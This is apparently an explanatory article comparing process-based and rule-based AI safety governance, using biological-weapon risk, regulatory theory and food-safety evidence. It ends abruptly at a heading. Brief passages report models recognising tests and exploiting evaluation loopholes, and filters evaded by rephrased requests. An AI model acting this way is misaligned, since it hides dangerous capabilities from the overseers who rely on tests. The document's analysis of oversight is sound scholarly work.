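# Process-based and rule-based approaches to AI safety governance

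## What is the difference between process-based and rule-based governance?

AI safety governance is the body of laws, regulations, technical standards and company policies that aim to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Much of the debate about it concerns the form requirements should take. Rule-based governance relies on fixed rules, which state in advance what a company must do or achieve, so that anyone can tell from the text whether the company has complied. Process-based governance relies on process duties, which require a company to assess the risks of what it makes, plan how to reduce them, act on the plan, keep records and revise the plan, but let it choose the safety measures itself.

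Regulators of food, chemicals and offshore oil used both forms long before governments turned to AI, and most of the vocabulary comes from scholars who studied those industries. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) describes a shift in AI governance discussions from general principles towards specific rules, evaluations and commitments. This shift has made the choice between the two forms more pressing, because a government that writes specific requirements has to decide whether to specify the safeguard, the result, or how the company must manage the risk.

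The companies involved are mainly frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Before releasing a model, a developer may run dangerous-capability tests to measure whether it can do particular harmful things. Many developers have also published a safety framework, which describes how they will assess and reduce severe risks from their models. At least 12 companies had published or announced one by November 2025, according to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). These frameworks commonly set capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which further safeguards are required.

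The example throughout this section is the risk that a model helps someone make a biological weapon. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that several companies released new models in 2025 with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons.

### Planning, acting and output

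Coglianese and Lazer (2003) give the standard account of the difference in *Management-Based Regulation*. Every organisation plans, then acts, and its actions produce outputs. It sells some of these outputs, while others, such as pollution, accidents and illness, affect other people. Regulators want to change the outputs that affect other people, but they can intervene at any of the three stages. Technology-based regulation applies at the acting stage and specifies technologies to use or steps to follow. Performance-based regulation applies at the output stage and specifies results that the organisation must reach or avoid. Management-based regulation applies at the planning stage and requires the organisation to work out for itself how it will serve the public goal, within criteria that the regulator sets.

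Those criteria determine what a plan must contain. According to Coglianese and Lazer, a typical plan must identify hazards, set out actions to reduce them, establish procedures for monitoring and correcting problems, provide for staff training, and include a way to evaluate and improve the whole arrangement. Some regulators approve plans in advance, some review them only during an inspection or after an accident, and some rely on private auditors. A full process duty requires a company to carry out its plan as well as make one, but not all regulators require both. A Massachusetts law, for example, required companies to plan how to reduce their use of toxic chemicals but not to follow those plans.

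Technology-based and performance-based requirements are both fixed rules, since the regulator decides the conduct or the result in advance. Scholars call law built on process duties "management-based regulation". Process-based governance can also exist without a law or regulator, when a developer includes the same steps in its own safety framework.

The *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, part of a 2018 study of high-hazard industries by the US National Academies, later added a type for general duties, such as keeping a workplace free from recognised hazards. It classifies requirements by whether they command a means or an end, and by whether they address one contributor to a problem ("micro") or the whole problem ("macro"). Process duties are macro-means because they require a company to take certain actions, which direct its managers to the whole problem. General duties are macro-ends.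 The examples below show how the four types of requirement would differ for biological weapons. Their wording is illustrative and isn't taken from any actual law.

| Form | Example | Stage of intervention | National Academies' type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required safeguard | "The developer must run a filter that blocks requests for help in making any pathogen on the official list." | Acting | Micro-means |
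| Performance standard | "In the official test, the model must give usable help in fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts." | Output | Micro-ends |
| Process duty | "The developer must assess how its models could help someone make a biological weapon, reduce that risk, report on both every three months, and revise its measures in light of what it finds." | Planning, then acting | Macro-means |
| Principle | "The developer must keep its models safe from use in biological weapons." | Left open | Macro-ends |

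### What the developer must do and what an inspector can check

To comply with the required safeguard, the developer only has to install the filter and leave it running. An inspector can confirm that the filter is active in the released product and test whether it blocks requests about the listed pathogens. The National Academies say that rules of this kind give clear instructions and are easy to monitor. They also point out that such rules are less directly tied to the harm they are meant to prevent, and leave a company little room to switch to a better method when one appears. A developer still complies in full if a cleverly reworded request gets past its filter, or if it lets thieves copy the model and run it without the filter.

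The performance standard leaves the method open. The developer may filter requests, remove certain biology from the training data, train the model to refuse, or combine these, so long as the failure rate stays under the limit. The inspector reruns the test and counts the failures, so the standard depends heavily on the quality of the test. Nobody can count the attacks that a safeguard prevented, so the failure rate serves as a proxy for the outcome the public cares about. Coglianese and Lazer accept such proxies where they correlate well with the real outcome. For AI models, that correlation is in some doubt. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could go undetected before release.

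The process duty requires far more work from the developer. Its staff have to map how a model could help, from explaining published papers to diagnosing a failed experiment, and test for each of these. They choose safeguards and record their reasons. After release, they monitor how people use the model and revisit the analysis when an incident or a new test contradicts it. Managers in other industries call this loop "plan-do-check-act", and Coglianese and Crum, in *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025), propose it as the main model for regulating AI. Similar processes are already widespread. Reed, Austria and colleagues, in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), compared the British regimes for online content and financial services, data protection law, and the EU's AI Act, and found that all of them include the same stages of identifying risks, adding safeguards, monitoring for failure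 and improving.

A process duty gives a company only limited freedom. As the National Academies stress, management requirements prescribe actions, and a company may not substitute actions of another kind. For example, a developer that must assess risks would be in breach if it did not, even if it had an excellent filter.

It is easier to check whether a developer has met the formal requirements of a process duty than whether it has done the work well. An inspector can quickly see whether the report came out on time and covers the required subjects. To find out whether the developer followed its plan, the inspector needs access to the company's systems and staff. Judging the quality of the analysis takes someone who knows roughly as much about biology and machine learning as the people who wrote it, and the National Academies list regulatory agencies' lack of such expertise as a disadvantage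 of the whole approach. An inspector who only reads the documents will miss paper compliance, in which a company produces the required documents without reducing the risk.

The principle doesn't list tasks, so the developer has to decide what "safe" requires, and the inspector has to judge, case by case, whether the developer's conduct was good enough. In practice, this judgement often comes after something has gone wrong, when a court or regulator imposes liability or a penalty. The National Academies doubt that penalties after the event can be the only form of control where the harm could be catastrophic, and a biological weapon is a clear example of such harm.

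Suppose someone publishes a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's filter three weeks after the model's release. A developer bound by the required safeguard has no further duty until the regulator amends the rule. Under the performance standard, whether the developer still complies depends on whether the official test includes the new phrasing. A developer with a process duty should discover the problem through its own monitoring and must then respond, and failing to monitor would itself be a breach. The principle presumably requires a response too, but the developer may not learn how much it must do until a regulator or judge has ruled.

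### Precise rules and broad principles

A requirement can be precise or broad regardless of the stage at which it intervenes. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) explain the contrast with road traffic. A speed limit of 70 miles per hour is a rule because the policymaker settles its content when drafting it, so drivers know beforehand what it allows. "Drive at a reasonable speed" is a principle, which the driver has to interpret and an official then applies to the particular case. For AI, their example of a principle is that frontier systems "should be safe and secure", and their example of a rule is that a developer must evaluate a frontier system for dangerous capabilities before releasing it.

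The two approaches are ends of a spectrum, and a requirement can move along it. For example, a statute might require "appropriate" testing, a regulator might then list the tests, and a standards body might set the protocol for each.

Process duties differ from principles, although both leave choices to the company. Schuett and colleagues list management-based regulation among the names for principle-based regulation, but note that some scholars think the labels differ in substance. The duty in the table to report every three months is process-based, yet it is precise, since the dates of the reports show whether the developer has met it. A regulator could make it more precise by listing the pathogens to consider or naming the executive who must sign, and it would remain a process duty as long as the developer chose the safeguards. Conversely, "install adequate filters" belongs to the acting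 stage but is about as vague as a principle. Even Schuett and colleagues' sample rule for AI prescribes an assessment, which is one step of a process.

Planning duties in existing law also range from loose to detailed. Coglianese and Lazer contrast the Massachusetts regulations, which call for "a good faith and reasonable effort" by companies to find ways of using fewer toxic chemicals, with a federal rule on chemical accidents. The federal rule lists eight matters that a plant's operating procedures must address, from initial startup to equipment inspections, and requires refresher training at least every three years. According to Coglianese and Lazer, inspectors can only judge compliance arbitrarily if the criteria are loose, but very tight criteria take away the flexibility that was the reason for choosing planning duties.

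How a reporting duty is classified also depends on its purpose. Coglianese and Lazer treat disclosure meant to inform the public as a goal in its own right, which a regulator could pursue by any of the methods. They count a reporting duty as an elementary form of management-based regulation if it is meant to make managers face the harm their company may cause. The fuller form requires the company to base plans and procedures on what it learns. A risk report is a recurring document in which a developer assesses the overall risk from its models and explains its decisions. How substantial a process duty it is therefore depends on what the developer must do in response.

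Keeping the two distinctions apart also helps in weighing criticism. More precise drafting can answer the objection that process-based governance is vague, but not the objection that developers choose their own safeguards, since they would still do so even if the requirements were precise about dates and contents.

### Other names for the same idea

The older literature uses a confusing range of labels for process-based regulation. Coglianese and Lazer trace "enforced self-regulation" and "mandated self-regulation" to works of 1982, and "reflexive" regulation, "systems-based" standards and "process-based" standards to the 1990s. A developer that voluntarily writes a safety framework is regulating itself, but under enforced self-regulation the state requires the company to make such rules and can punish it for failing to. "Meta-regulation" means that the regulator oversees the company's own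 rule-making, and Coglianese and Lazer similarly describe the government as a "meta-manager". The National Academies also put "safety case regulation" in this group. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use.

The label "performance-based" is the most likely to mislead. It usually refers to performance standards, which require a measurable result but leave the means open. Some professionals, however, apply it to management requirements, which The Regulatory Review's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2017) treats as a mistake. In AI policy, the popular word is "guardrails". Coglianese and Crum use it only for fixed rules and compare management-based regulation to a leash, which allows movement but needs a person holding the other end.

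### Regimes that mix the forms

Pure versions of either approach are rare. The National Academies' *Considerations for Choosing a Regulatory Design* draws on case studies of pipelines and offshore oil and gas in the United States, Canada, Britain and Norway, and finds that safety regulators in each country use all four types together. American meat plants must write their own food safety plans and also meet numerical limits on certain bacteria. Coglianese and Crum expect AI regulation to combine forms in the same way. A regulator might require a chatbot to give a fixed response, such as details of a crisis line, when a user asks for help with self-harm, and also require the developer to use a risk management system to look for dangers nobody has yet listed.

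A law on biological weapons could likewise fix some requirements and leave others open. It might require every frontier developer to test for the capability before release and report by a set date, let the developer choose its safeguards, and impose a general duty of safety to cover conduct the drafters did not foresee. Capability thresholds already mix the two approaches. Like a fixed rule, a threshold specifies in advance the level of ability that triggers further protection, but the developer usually writes the threshold, designs the test and judges whether the model has crossed it.

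## When does process work better than fixed rules, and does AI fit?

Whether a regulator should fix a requirement in advance or leave the choice to the company depends largely on what the regulator can find out, and at what cost. Coglianese and Lazer first imagine a government that can do research, monitor companies and enforce the law for free. Every form of requirement would work equally well for this government. It could write an endlessly detailed list of required safeguards and update it whenever technology changed. It could also measure each company's harm exactly and tax the company for it, or read every company's plan and see at once whether it was good.

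Coglianese and Lazer look for the form of regulation that meets a given goal at the lowest combined cost to the regulator and the companies. They assume that a company can usually work out how to reduce the harm it causes more cheaply than the government can. But the company has little reason to spend money on protecting other people, or to tell the government what it knows. A process duty is meant to put the company's knowledge to public use, and Coglianese and Lazer identify when this is most worth trying.

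### Measuring the harm and comparing the companies

One condition is that the harm, and anything closely correlated with it, would be expensive for the government to measure. Carbon dioxide emissions are cheap to measure because a regulator can calculate them from what a plant uses, without a detector on every chimney. The other condition is that companies differ from each other or change quickly. Coglianese and Lazer call an industry homogeneous only if most companies operate in similar ways at a given time and their technology stays stable over the years. Each condition can be present or absent, which gives four possible situations.

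| | Companies are alike and their technology is stable | Companies differ or their technology changes fast |
|---|---|---|
| Harm is cheap to measure | Required safeguards and performance standards are both workable | Performance standards |
| Harm is costly to measure | Required safeguards | Process duties |

Required safeguards suit an industry of similar companies because the regulator only has to find a good method once. If the companies differ, the same safeguard will make some of them spend too much and leave others doing too little. Requiring a particular safeguard also removes companies' reason to look for a better method. A performance standard preserves that incentive by letting companies choose their method, but it is of little use if an inspector can't tell whether a company has reached the required result.

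In the bottom right cell, the regulator can't specify the right safeguard or measure the harm. Companies' knowledge advantage over the regulator is also greatest here, so letting them choose their own safeguards has the largest potential benefit. The regulator can still set out what a competent search for hazards involves and check that companies carry out their own plans. The American meat industry came to fit this description. Inspectors used to examine carcasses by sight and smell, which rarely reveals bacteria, while plants were adopting faster and more varied production methods. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture began requiring each plant to identify and control its own hazards.

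A process duty may also lead companies to improvements they would otherwise miss. Companies often don't look for safety measures, even ones that would save them money, because they expect searching to cost more than they would gain. Once the law makes them search, they may voluntarily adopt some of what they find. Other measures will benefit the public at the company's expense, and Coglianese and Lazer note that the regulator may have to compel those.

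Coglianese and Lazer acknowledge that the table has limits. It holds "all other things being equal", and they think process duties might sometimes be the best choice even for a homogeneous industry. More importantly, the bottom right cell shows that the alternatives work badly, which doesn't prove that process duties work well. For these duties to work, the regulator must understand the goal in general terms, even if it can't measure progress towards it. It must also be able to make companies take the goal seriously, or they probably won't carry out costly plans. Coglianese and Crum cite studies in which pollution and foodborne illness fell after planning laws, but add that such results are never guaranteed.

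### The cost of deciding in advance

Economists have studied the related choice of whether to settle a law's content before or after people act. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, calls the first kind of law a rule and the second a standard. His "standard" is a principle, such as "drive at a reasonable speed". A performance standard is a rule in his sense, because the regulator sets the required result beforehand.

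Kaplow argues that rules typically cost more to create because the lawmaker has to work out the right answer in advance. Standards tend to cost more to use because everyone subject to a standard has to work out what it requires, and a court or regulator has to do the same when judging what they did. The better choice therefore depends on how often people will apply the law.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rule costs 10 to write and 1 each time someone applies it, while a standard costs 1 to write and 4 each time. The rule costs 9 more to write but saves 3 per case, so the two break even at three cases.

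| Cases before the law goes out of date | Total cost of the rule | Total cost of the standard |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 9 |
| 3 | 13 | 13 |
| 10 | 20 | 41 |

If the rule is outdated after two cases, the standard is cheaper. Replacing the rule after every two cases doesn't help, because six cases would then cost 36 under the rules and 25 under the standard.

Whether a detailed rule is worth writing depends on how many cases it will decide before it has to change. Fast change matters only because it reduces that number. A single AI law can cover activities with few cases and activities with very many. A handful of frontier developers each make a few major release decisions a year, so a detailed rule on release could be obsolete before it had been used enough to justify the work of writing it. Chatbots answer millions of requests, so a rule about what to tell a user who mentions self-harm might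 justify that work within a day.

The illustration leaves out the harm that follows when people misjudge what the law requires, which Kaplow's second point addresses. People are more likely to comply with a rule whose requirements they can easily learn than with a standard whose content is settled later. This favours rules if their content is right, but an outdated rule also effectively guides people towards the wrong conduct.

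Only part of Kaplow's analysis applies to process duties. Like a standard, a process duty leaves the choice of safeguards open, so the lawmaker doesn't have to research which one is best, and developers can change their safeguards without a new law. But a standard can be written in a few words, whereas the regulator has to write criteria for an adequate process, sometimes at length. The running costs also differ. A developer that must report every three months has to pay for each assessment, and somebody has to read it, even if nothing has changed.

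A court that applies a standard also decides whether the conduct was good enough, and other companies can learn from the ruling. Under a process duty, a developer may assess, act and report as the law demands without anyone ruling on whether its safeguards were adequate. A process duty does give the regulator information before any harm occurs, which a later judgement can't. Kaplow's analysis therefore supports leaving safeguards unspecified when few cases will arise before the right answer changes, but it doesn't show that developers will choose good ones.

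### Is AI too varied for fixed rules?

Coglianese and Crum place AI in the bottom right cell. They argue that regulation works by generalising, so it needs a fairly stable class of products that cause known problems for known reasons. AI is a collection of technologies. Some tools do one job, such as detecting skin cancer, while large language models write, code and do research. Models also differ in their internal design, training data and training settings, and small changes in any of these can alter the results considerably. The harms vary too. Coglianese and Crum discuss a fatal car crash, a teenager's suicide after social media platforms recommended content about self-harm, and biased hiring software. They also cite a Massachusetts Institute of Technology database of over 1,000 risks.

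Their best example of a fixed rule that would fail is a ban on using race as an input. A model could still discriminate through postcodes that correlate with race, and a strict ban might stop its developer from testing for the problem. Performance standards do little better, in their view, because the outputs that matter are too numerous, too hard to define or practically impossible for an outsider to monitor. They make an exception for narrow uses such as an AI braking system in a car, which can reasonably be given the same test as any other braking system.

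Coglianese and Crum return to the 2018 Arizona car crash to show what a process duty might add. The car's software detected a woman crossing the road 5.6 seconds before the collision but did not classify her as a pedestrian, and the driver supervising it was distracted. They suggest that an outside review of the company's safety plan might have led to more testing at night. This is speculative, and a fixed rule requiring night-time tests would have done the same. The argument for the process duty is that a reviewer could have raised the problem before any regulator thought to write that rule.

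They also compare fixed rules to the hand-written programming that machine learning has largely replaced, and process duties to machine learning itself. This argument is weaker, because a technology can adapt flexibly and still be subject to firm limits.

The variety they describe also extends well beyond the companies that most proposed AI safety laws would cover. AI as a whole ranges from film recommendations to autonomous cars, but frontier developers are few and build broadly similar products. It isn't obvious that they differ from one another more than chemical plants do. The better supported reasons for treating them as heterogeneous are the speed of change and the range of uses to which people put a single model. Bengio and colleagues report that recent gains increasingly came from techniques applied after initial training, including letting the model use more computing power while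 it works out an answer. A rule that identified dangerous models only by the computing power used in initial training would have missed much of that progress.

The harm from AI is hard to measure. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap": results on tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the real world. The gravest risks also have no accident record from which to calculate a rate. AI therefore fits the table reasonably well, but the second condition, that harm is hard to measure, is a problem for process duties too. Coglianese and Lazer's case for these duties rests on companies knowing more than the regulator. Developers do know more about their models and can see how customers use them. But if nobody can yet measure a danger, a developer has less of an advantage over the regulator than a meat plant does, and its risk assessment may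 be wrong for the same reason that a performance standard would be.

### The argument from complex systems

A complex system has many interacting parts, and understanding each part may not be enough to predict how the whole will behave. In *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025), Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen argue that AI has several features of such systems. One is that new abilities can appear abruptly. A language model's average error in predicting text falls smoothly as developers add data and computing power, but this trend doesn't show which practical tasks the model will be able to do. For example, OpenAI's o3 model solved over 25% of the problems in the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, while earlier models had solved 2%. The mathematician Terence Tao had expected the problems to remain too hard for AI for at least several years.

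AI failures can also spread. Many products run on the same model, so one flaw can appear in all of them. AI systems influence their own future inputs, as when a program's house price estimates affect real prices, which then feed into later estimates. If companies connect AI to power, water or financial networks, a fault in one system could set off faults in others.

Kolt and colleagues conclude that governance should work by feedback, as in environmental management, where authorities revise their measures as new information comes in. They doubt that very detailed rules can anticipate every contingency and think open-ended standards may be preferable on balance. The frameworks they review allow for revision but do not specify what information should prompt it. Kolt and colleagues do not consider this necessarily a defect, because it leaves regulators discretion to respond as conditions change.

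This is a good argument for laws that are quick to revise. Process duties are one way to achieve that, but an agency that could amend its rules every few months would be another. Complexity also limits what process duties can do. Each developer assesses its own models, yet some of the harms that Kolt and colleagues describe arise from interactions between several companies' systems, or between AI and the institutions that use it. A developer could carry out its process conscientiously and still miss these harms.

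Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, applies complexity to regulation itself. Paz argues that companies respond to a law by redesigning products to fit a lighter category, moving work elsewhere or passing risk on to their customers, so compliance can rise while the harm reappears where nobody is checking for it. The short white paper offers no data on how often this happens. Paz mainly criticizes sorting AI systems into risk categories, but also thinks audits and safety documents can create a false sense of control. If so, complexity is an argument against some process duties as well as fixed rules.

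### Seven assumptions and the evidence for them

Schuett and colleagues make the most explicit case for starting with broad requirements for frontier AI. They advise governments to begin mainly with principles, supervise developers closely, build up expertise quickly and add more rules as knowledge improves. Although they write about principles, their argument also bears on process duties, because they want developers to choose safeguards based on risk assessments. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, adopts their advice and recommends setting requirements that companies must meet without prescribing in much detail how to meet them.

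The advice rests on seven assumptions, labelled A to G, and Schuett and colleagues accept that a more rule-heavy approach might be better if any of them fails. They published the list in 2024, so it can be compared with later research findings.

The first assumption is that the risks of frontier AI are poorly understood and change quickly (A). This still holds, but more for some risks than others. Bengio and colleagues find robust evidence on some risks, such as harm from AI-generated media and weaknesses in cybersecurity. Evidence on risks from future capabilities comes from modelling, laboratory studies and theory. The case for flexible requirements is therefore stronger for the more speculative risks than for those with a record of real incidents.

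Schuett and colleagues also assume that many safety practices are at an early stage (B), which would make prescribing them now premature. The evidence for this is strong. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) identifies unresolved problems at every stage of managing risk, from planning to mitigation. Most existing AI risk management standards predate frontier AI and address systems built for narrow tasks. Methods for anticipating misuse are immature, and most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

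Assumption B creates a problem for process duties, because risk assessment is itself one of the immature practices. A law can require a developer to assess its risks, but it can't supply a reliable method. Ziosi and colleagues distinguish problems on which experts disagree from those where experts agree but companies have failed to put the answer into practice. For the second kind, a regulator may already be able to write a fixed rule.

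The next assumption is that developers are best placed to invent better safety practices (C). Schuett and colleagues point out that these companies employ many leading safety researchers, pay well and can give staff unrestricted access to models. They also credit OpenAI with developing reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's judgements of its answers. Direct evidence from the past two years is scarce. Ziosi and colleagues say that academic researchers, standards bodies and outside evaluators could solve some of the open problems, which suggests the assumption is too broad. It probably holds best for work that needs deep access to a model, and developers' advantage would shrink if they gave outsiders more access.

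Few people would dispute that developers' incentives differ from the public interest (D). Bengio and colleagues report that the pace of development can push companies to put speed ahead of risk management, and that companies have reasons to withhold important information. Schuett and colleagues admit that it is less clear whether this favors rules or principles. A company with poor incentives might abuse the freedom to choose its own safeguards, which favors rules, but it might also obey the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose, which favors principles. The assumption supports close supervision under either approach.

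The assumption that regulators have limited expertise and access to information (E) is in tension with the assumption that they are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules (F). Bengio and colleagues support E, finding that rapid development makes it harder for institutions to build the capacity to govern AI. Schuett and colleagues defend F, arguing that judging a solution is much easier than devising one and that regulators can call in outside experts.

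People can often judge work they couldn't produce themselves. A building inspector, for example, can recognise a sound bridge design without being able to create one. But the inspector relies on accepted calculations and a long record of bridges that stood or fell. Regulators of frontier AI have nothing comparable, and the evaluation gap affects anyone who judges a model from its test results. Some rules would be easier to enforce than a judgement about overall risk. For example, a regulator could require certain security measures against model theft without settling how dangerous the model is. Assumption F is central to the argument, but there is little direct evidence for it.

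The last assumption is that frontier developers can cope with uncertainty about what the law requires (G), because they are few, large and rich. This is plausible for the leading companies, given the hundreds of billions of dollars in announced data-centre spending that Bengio and colleagues describe, but less so for smaller developers that reach the frontier. Companies that can bear a requirement may also be unwilling to. *From Turing to Tomorrow* warns that companies might leave the British market rather than accept duties that they do not already meet elsewhere.

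On this evidence, the assumptions about immature knowledge are the best supported, and they are good reasons to avoid detailed rules about safeguards for now. There is much less evidence for the assumptions that would make open requirements work well, especially the assumption that regulators can tell good practice from bad.

### When errors cannot be undone

All these arguments for process duties depend on a company learning by making a plan, discovering that part of it was wrong, and correcting it. The most serious objection is that this works only if people survive the error and can repair it. A meat plant that finds contamination can stop the line, recall the product and change its procedure. The people who fell ill were harmed, but the damage is limited and the next batch is safer. Learning this way requires that someone notices the error, that losses stay limited, and that the correction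 comes before the damage spreads much further.

AI could fail to meet each of these conditions. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can copy and run it. Bengio and colleagues note that nobody can recall such a model afterwards, and that users can remove its safeguards more easily. A developer that later discovered the model could help someone make a biological weapon could use that discovery to improve its assessment, but it could do nothing about the copies. If someone then released a contagious pathogen, improving the safety framework would not undo the harm.

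Speed is a separate problem. Kolt and colleagues observe that by the time anyone properly understands an AI system's effects, it may be too late to intervene effectively. They compare AI with a pandemic, in which border closures work far better before the disease has spread. When harm spreads exponentially, the harm from delay multiplies, while the burdens of acting early tend only to add up. A harm that doubled every week would grow more than 8,000-fold in the thirteen weeks between two quarterly reports. Paz adds that some changes, such as one company's dominance of a market or society's dependence on an infrastructure, become very hard to reverse even without a dramatic event.

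The objection also applies to regulators who write fixed rules in response to accidents. It does not apply in the same way to limits that a government sets and keeps in place without waiting for evidence of harm. Schuett and colleagues mention two possible limits: a list of abilities that models may not have, and a cap on the computing power used to train a model. Such limits don't depend on society surviving a first mistake, though they could be badly drawn and costly.

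Defenders of process duties can answer that companies may learn from warnings before a disaster happens. A failed safety test, a blocked attempt at misuse or a near miss can all show that a plan is inadequate. Kolt and colleagues propose that regulators act on such incomplete information, for example by tightening safety standards when interim results from adversarial testing reveal a dangerous ability. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes a more formal system, modelled on the bank regulation that followed the 2008 financial crisis. One part would send reports of problems through a coordinator to those who can defend against them. The other part would adjust safety buffers as risks built up inside developers, including risks that several developers share. That would partly fill the gap left by assessments that each cover only one company.

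Early warnings help most when danger grows gradually and visibly. They help much less if an ability appears abruptly, or if a model behaves well because it recognises that it is being tested. Bank stress tests were designed after many banks had failed, whereas the proposed system for AI is a specification for others to try. Warnings are also useful only if somebody has a duty to act on them.

Another reply is to release models in stages. A developer can first offer a model to a small group of users on its own servers, watch what they do and widen access only if no serious problem appears. The developer can still withdraw the model, so many errors stay small enough to correct. This works well for faults that show up in ordinary use, such as bad medical advice or a filter that is easy to evade. It works less well against a danger that needs only one capable and malicious user, who may not be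 in the trial group or may hide his purpose. It also doesn't protect against theft, or against harm from a model the developer uses internally before release. Once the developer publishes the weights, it can no longer restrict access or withdraw the model.

The third reply moves the assessment to before the dangerous step. Schuett and colleagues suggest that developers could be required to submit a safety case before deploying a new frontier system. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would start earlier, before training. At first, companies would only have to notify the government of planned frontier training runs. As risks rose, regulators could require a risk assessment before each run and eventually require their approval, as governments already do for rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments. They would refuse a run unless they were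 satisfied that the risks were low enough.

Prior approval answers the objection most directly, because nobody has to suffer the harm in order to learn from it. It also adds what amounts to a fixed rule to the process duty at the most important point, since the developer still chooses its safeguards but may not proceed until someone else accepts the result. But the regulator has to predict the abilities of a model that doesn't yet exist, using methods that don't reliably predict the behaviour of existing models. It might therefore block harmless systems if it demands strong proof of safety, or it could approve a catastrophic one if it accepts weak proof.

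In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) argues that companies should adopt rough safety commitments early and improve them through use, much as they improve their products, rather than wait for better methods. He reasons that well-grounded answers about a danger such as AI-assisted weapons may not be available until models that clearly pose it exist, and that mature risk management could take decades. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and discloses a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI, so he is not a neutral judge of how much freedom developers should have.

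Karnofsky's proposal applies to safety practices and doesn't justify releasing a dangerous model to see what happens. Testing rough practices on models that can't yet cause a catastrophe is a sensible way to prepare for ones that can. But the experience is useful only if the practices improve faster than the models, and when Karnofsky wrote, companies had published few revisions of their commitments. He also concedes that governments will find it harder to iterate than companies do, since every change to a law can mean a new political fight. He suggests that laws require broad features, such as outside audits, and leave the details to companies. Companies could then improve the details, but this leaves open who would stop a developer whose practices had fallen behind its models.

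## Has process-based regulation worked in other industries?

Governments have imposed process duties on food plants, chemical works and oil platforms for over thirty years. Several studies of harms common enough to count have found that they fell moderately after laws requiring planning took effect, although many of those laws also contained fixed rules. Disasters are too rare for such studies, so the evidence on them comes mainly from inquiries into what went wrong.

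### Food safety

Hazard analysis and critical control points (HACCP) is a method for preventing contamination during production, instead of looking for it in the finished food. The American company Pillsbury developed it in the 1960s while making food for astronauts. US regulators issued rules requiring it for seafood in 1995, for meat and poultry in 1996, and for fruit and vegetable juice in 2001. The table shows the steps at an invented apple juice plant, with illustrative figures.

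| Step | What the plant does |
|---|---|
| Analyse the hazards | Staff draw a flow chart from the delivery of fruit to the sealed bottle. They note that apples may carry *E. coli* from animal droppings. |
| Find the critical control points | They identify heating as the last stage at which the plant can kill the bacteria. |
| Set a critical limit | They decide that all juice must stay at 71°C or above for at least six seconds. |
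| Monitor | A sensor records the temperature, and a worker checks the readings every hour. |
| Correct | If the temperature drops, staff hold back the affected juice, find the cause and stop it from recurring. |
| Verify | A supervisor checks the sensor's accuracy and reviews whether the whole plan is working. |
| Keep records | The plant stores the plan, the readings and a note of every correction for inspectors. |

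The company makes these choices itself. As Coglianese and Lazer explain, American regulators publish guides with examples of hazards and remedies, but don't require plants to use them. A plant also doesn't need approval for its plan before it starts work. Inspectors can read the plan and the records later, and the company breaks the law if the plan is inadequate or if it ships contaminated food.

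The best estimate of HACCP's effect comes from a study of juice regulation. In *The economic impact of the Food and Drug Administration's Final Juice HACCP*, Minor and Parrett (2017) used government data on foodborne illness from 1998 to 2008. They used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group affected by a law with the change in an unaffected group, so that any trend common to both cancels out. They found that the rule prevented between 462 and 508 juice-related illnesses a year, and that its benefits compared favourably with its costs.

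This estimate is far below the official forecast. When the US Food and Drug Administration announced the rule, it estimated that juice caused 16,000 to 48,000 illnesses a year and that the rule would prevent at least 6,000 of them (FDA, 2001). The forecast and the later estimate probably count different things, since most food poisoning cases never appear in official records. The later estimate also depends on a small number of events. A review by Vojdani (2008) found only 21 reported juice outbreaks between 1995 and 2005, and a single outbreak in 1999 made 423 people ill, almost as many as the rule prevents in a year by that estimate.

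The juice rule is also a poor test of process duties alone, because it includes a strict performance standard. Every plant's treatment must reduce the most resistant pathogen 100,000-fold, whether by pasteurisation, ultraviolet light or some other method. Plants that had been selling untreated juice had to start treating it or find an equivalent, which may account for much of the benefit. Coglianese and Crum cite the study as evidence that food safety planning reduces illness, but it supports planning combined with a fixed minimum reduction in pathogens, and only for one kind of food.

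The figures for meat cover a much larger industry but are less reliable. After the 1996 rule, the Department of Agriculture found *Salmonella* 10 to 60% less often, depending on the product. The combined incidence of seven bacterial infections that the government tracks fell by 23% between 1996 and 2001. Coglianese and Lazer, who report both figures, warn that neither comparison controls for other changes over the same period. For example, the Department introduced numerical limits on *Salmonella* along with the planning duty.

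Critics have also questioned the cost. *Federal Regulation of Food Safety*, a critical account from the free-market Mercatus Center, reports that the Department admitted it could not predict how far the meat rule would reduce illness. The Department calculated that a 14–17% reduction would cover the rule's estimated cost of $2.2 billion over twenty years. The 23% fall would be more than enough if the rule had caused all of it, but a study four years later concluded that the costs could plausibly exceed the benefits.

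Many companies did the planning badly. In 2000 and 2001 the Department examined 47 meat and poultry plants in depth and found significant violations in 44 of them, mostly because the hazard analysis was incomplete. The Department had inspectors in every plant, but they could judge only whether a plant was following its plan, not whether the plan was any good. Officials in the two largest inspection offices thought it might take up to five more years to review all the plans in their areas. Seafood inspectors visited each processor once a year, and in about half of those visits the production line they had chosen wasn't running, so they could only read the paperwork. Three years after the seafood rule took effect, most processors' plans still violated it.

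*Salmonella* became less common while most of the plants examined had incomplete hazard analyses. Perhaps an imperfect plan still catches the most obvious dangers, or the numerical limits caused most of the decline. The data can't separate the two explanations.

### Plans that nobody has to follow

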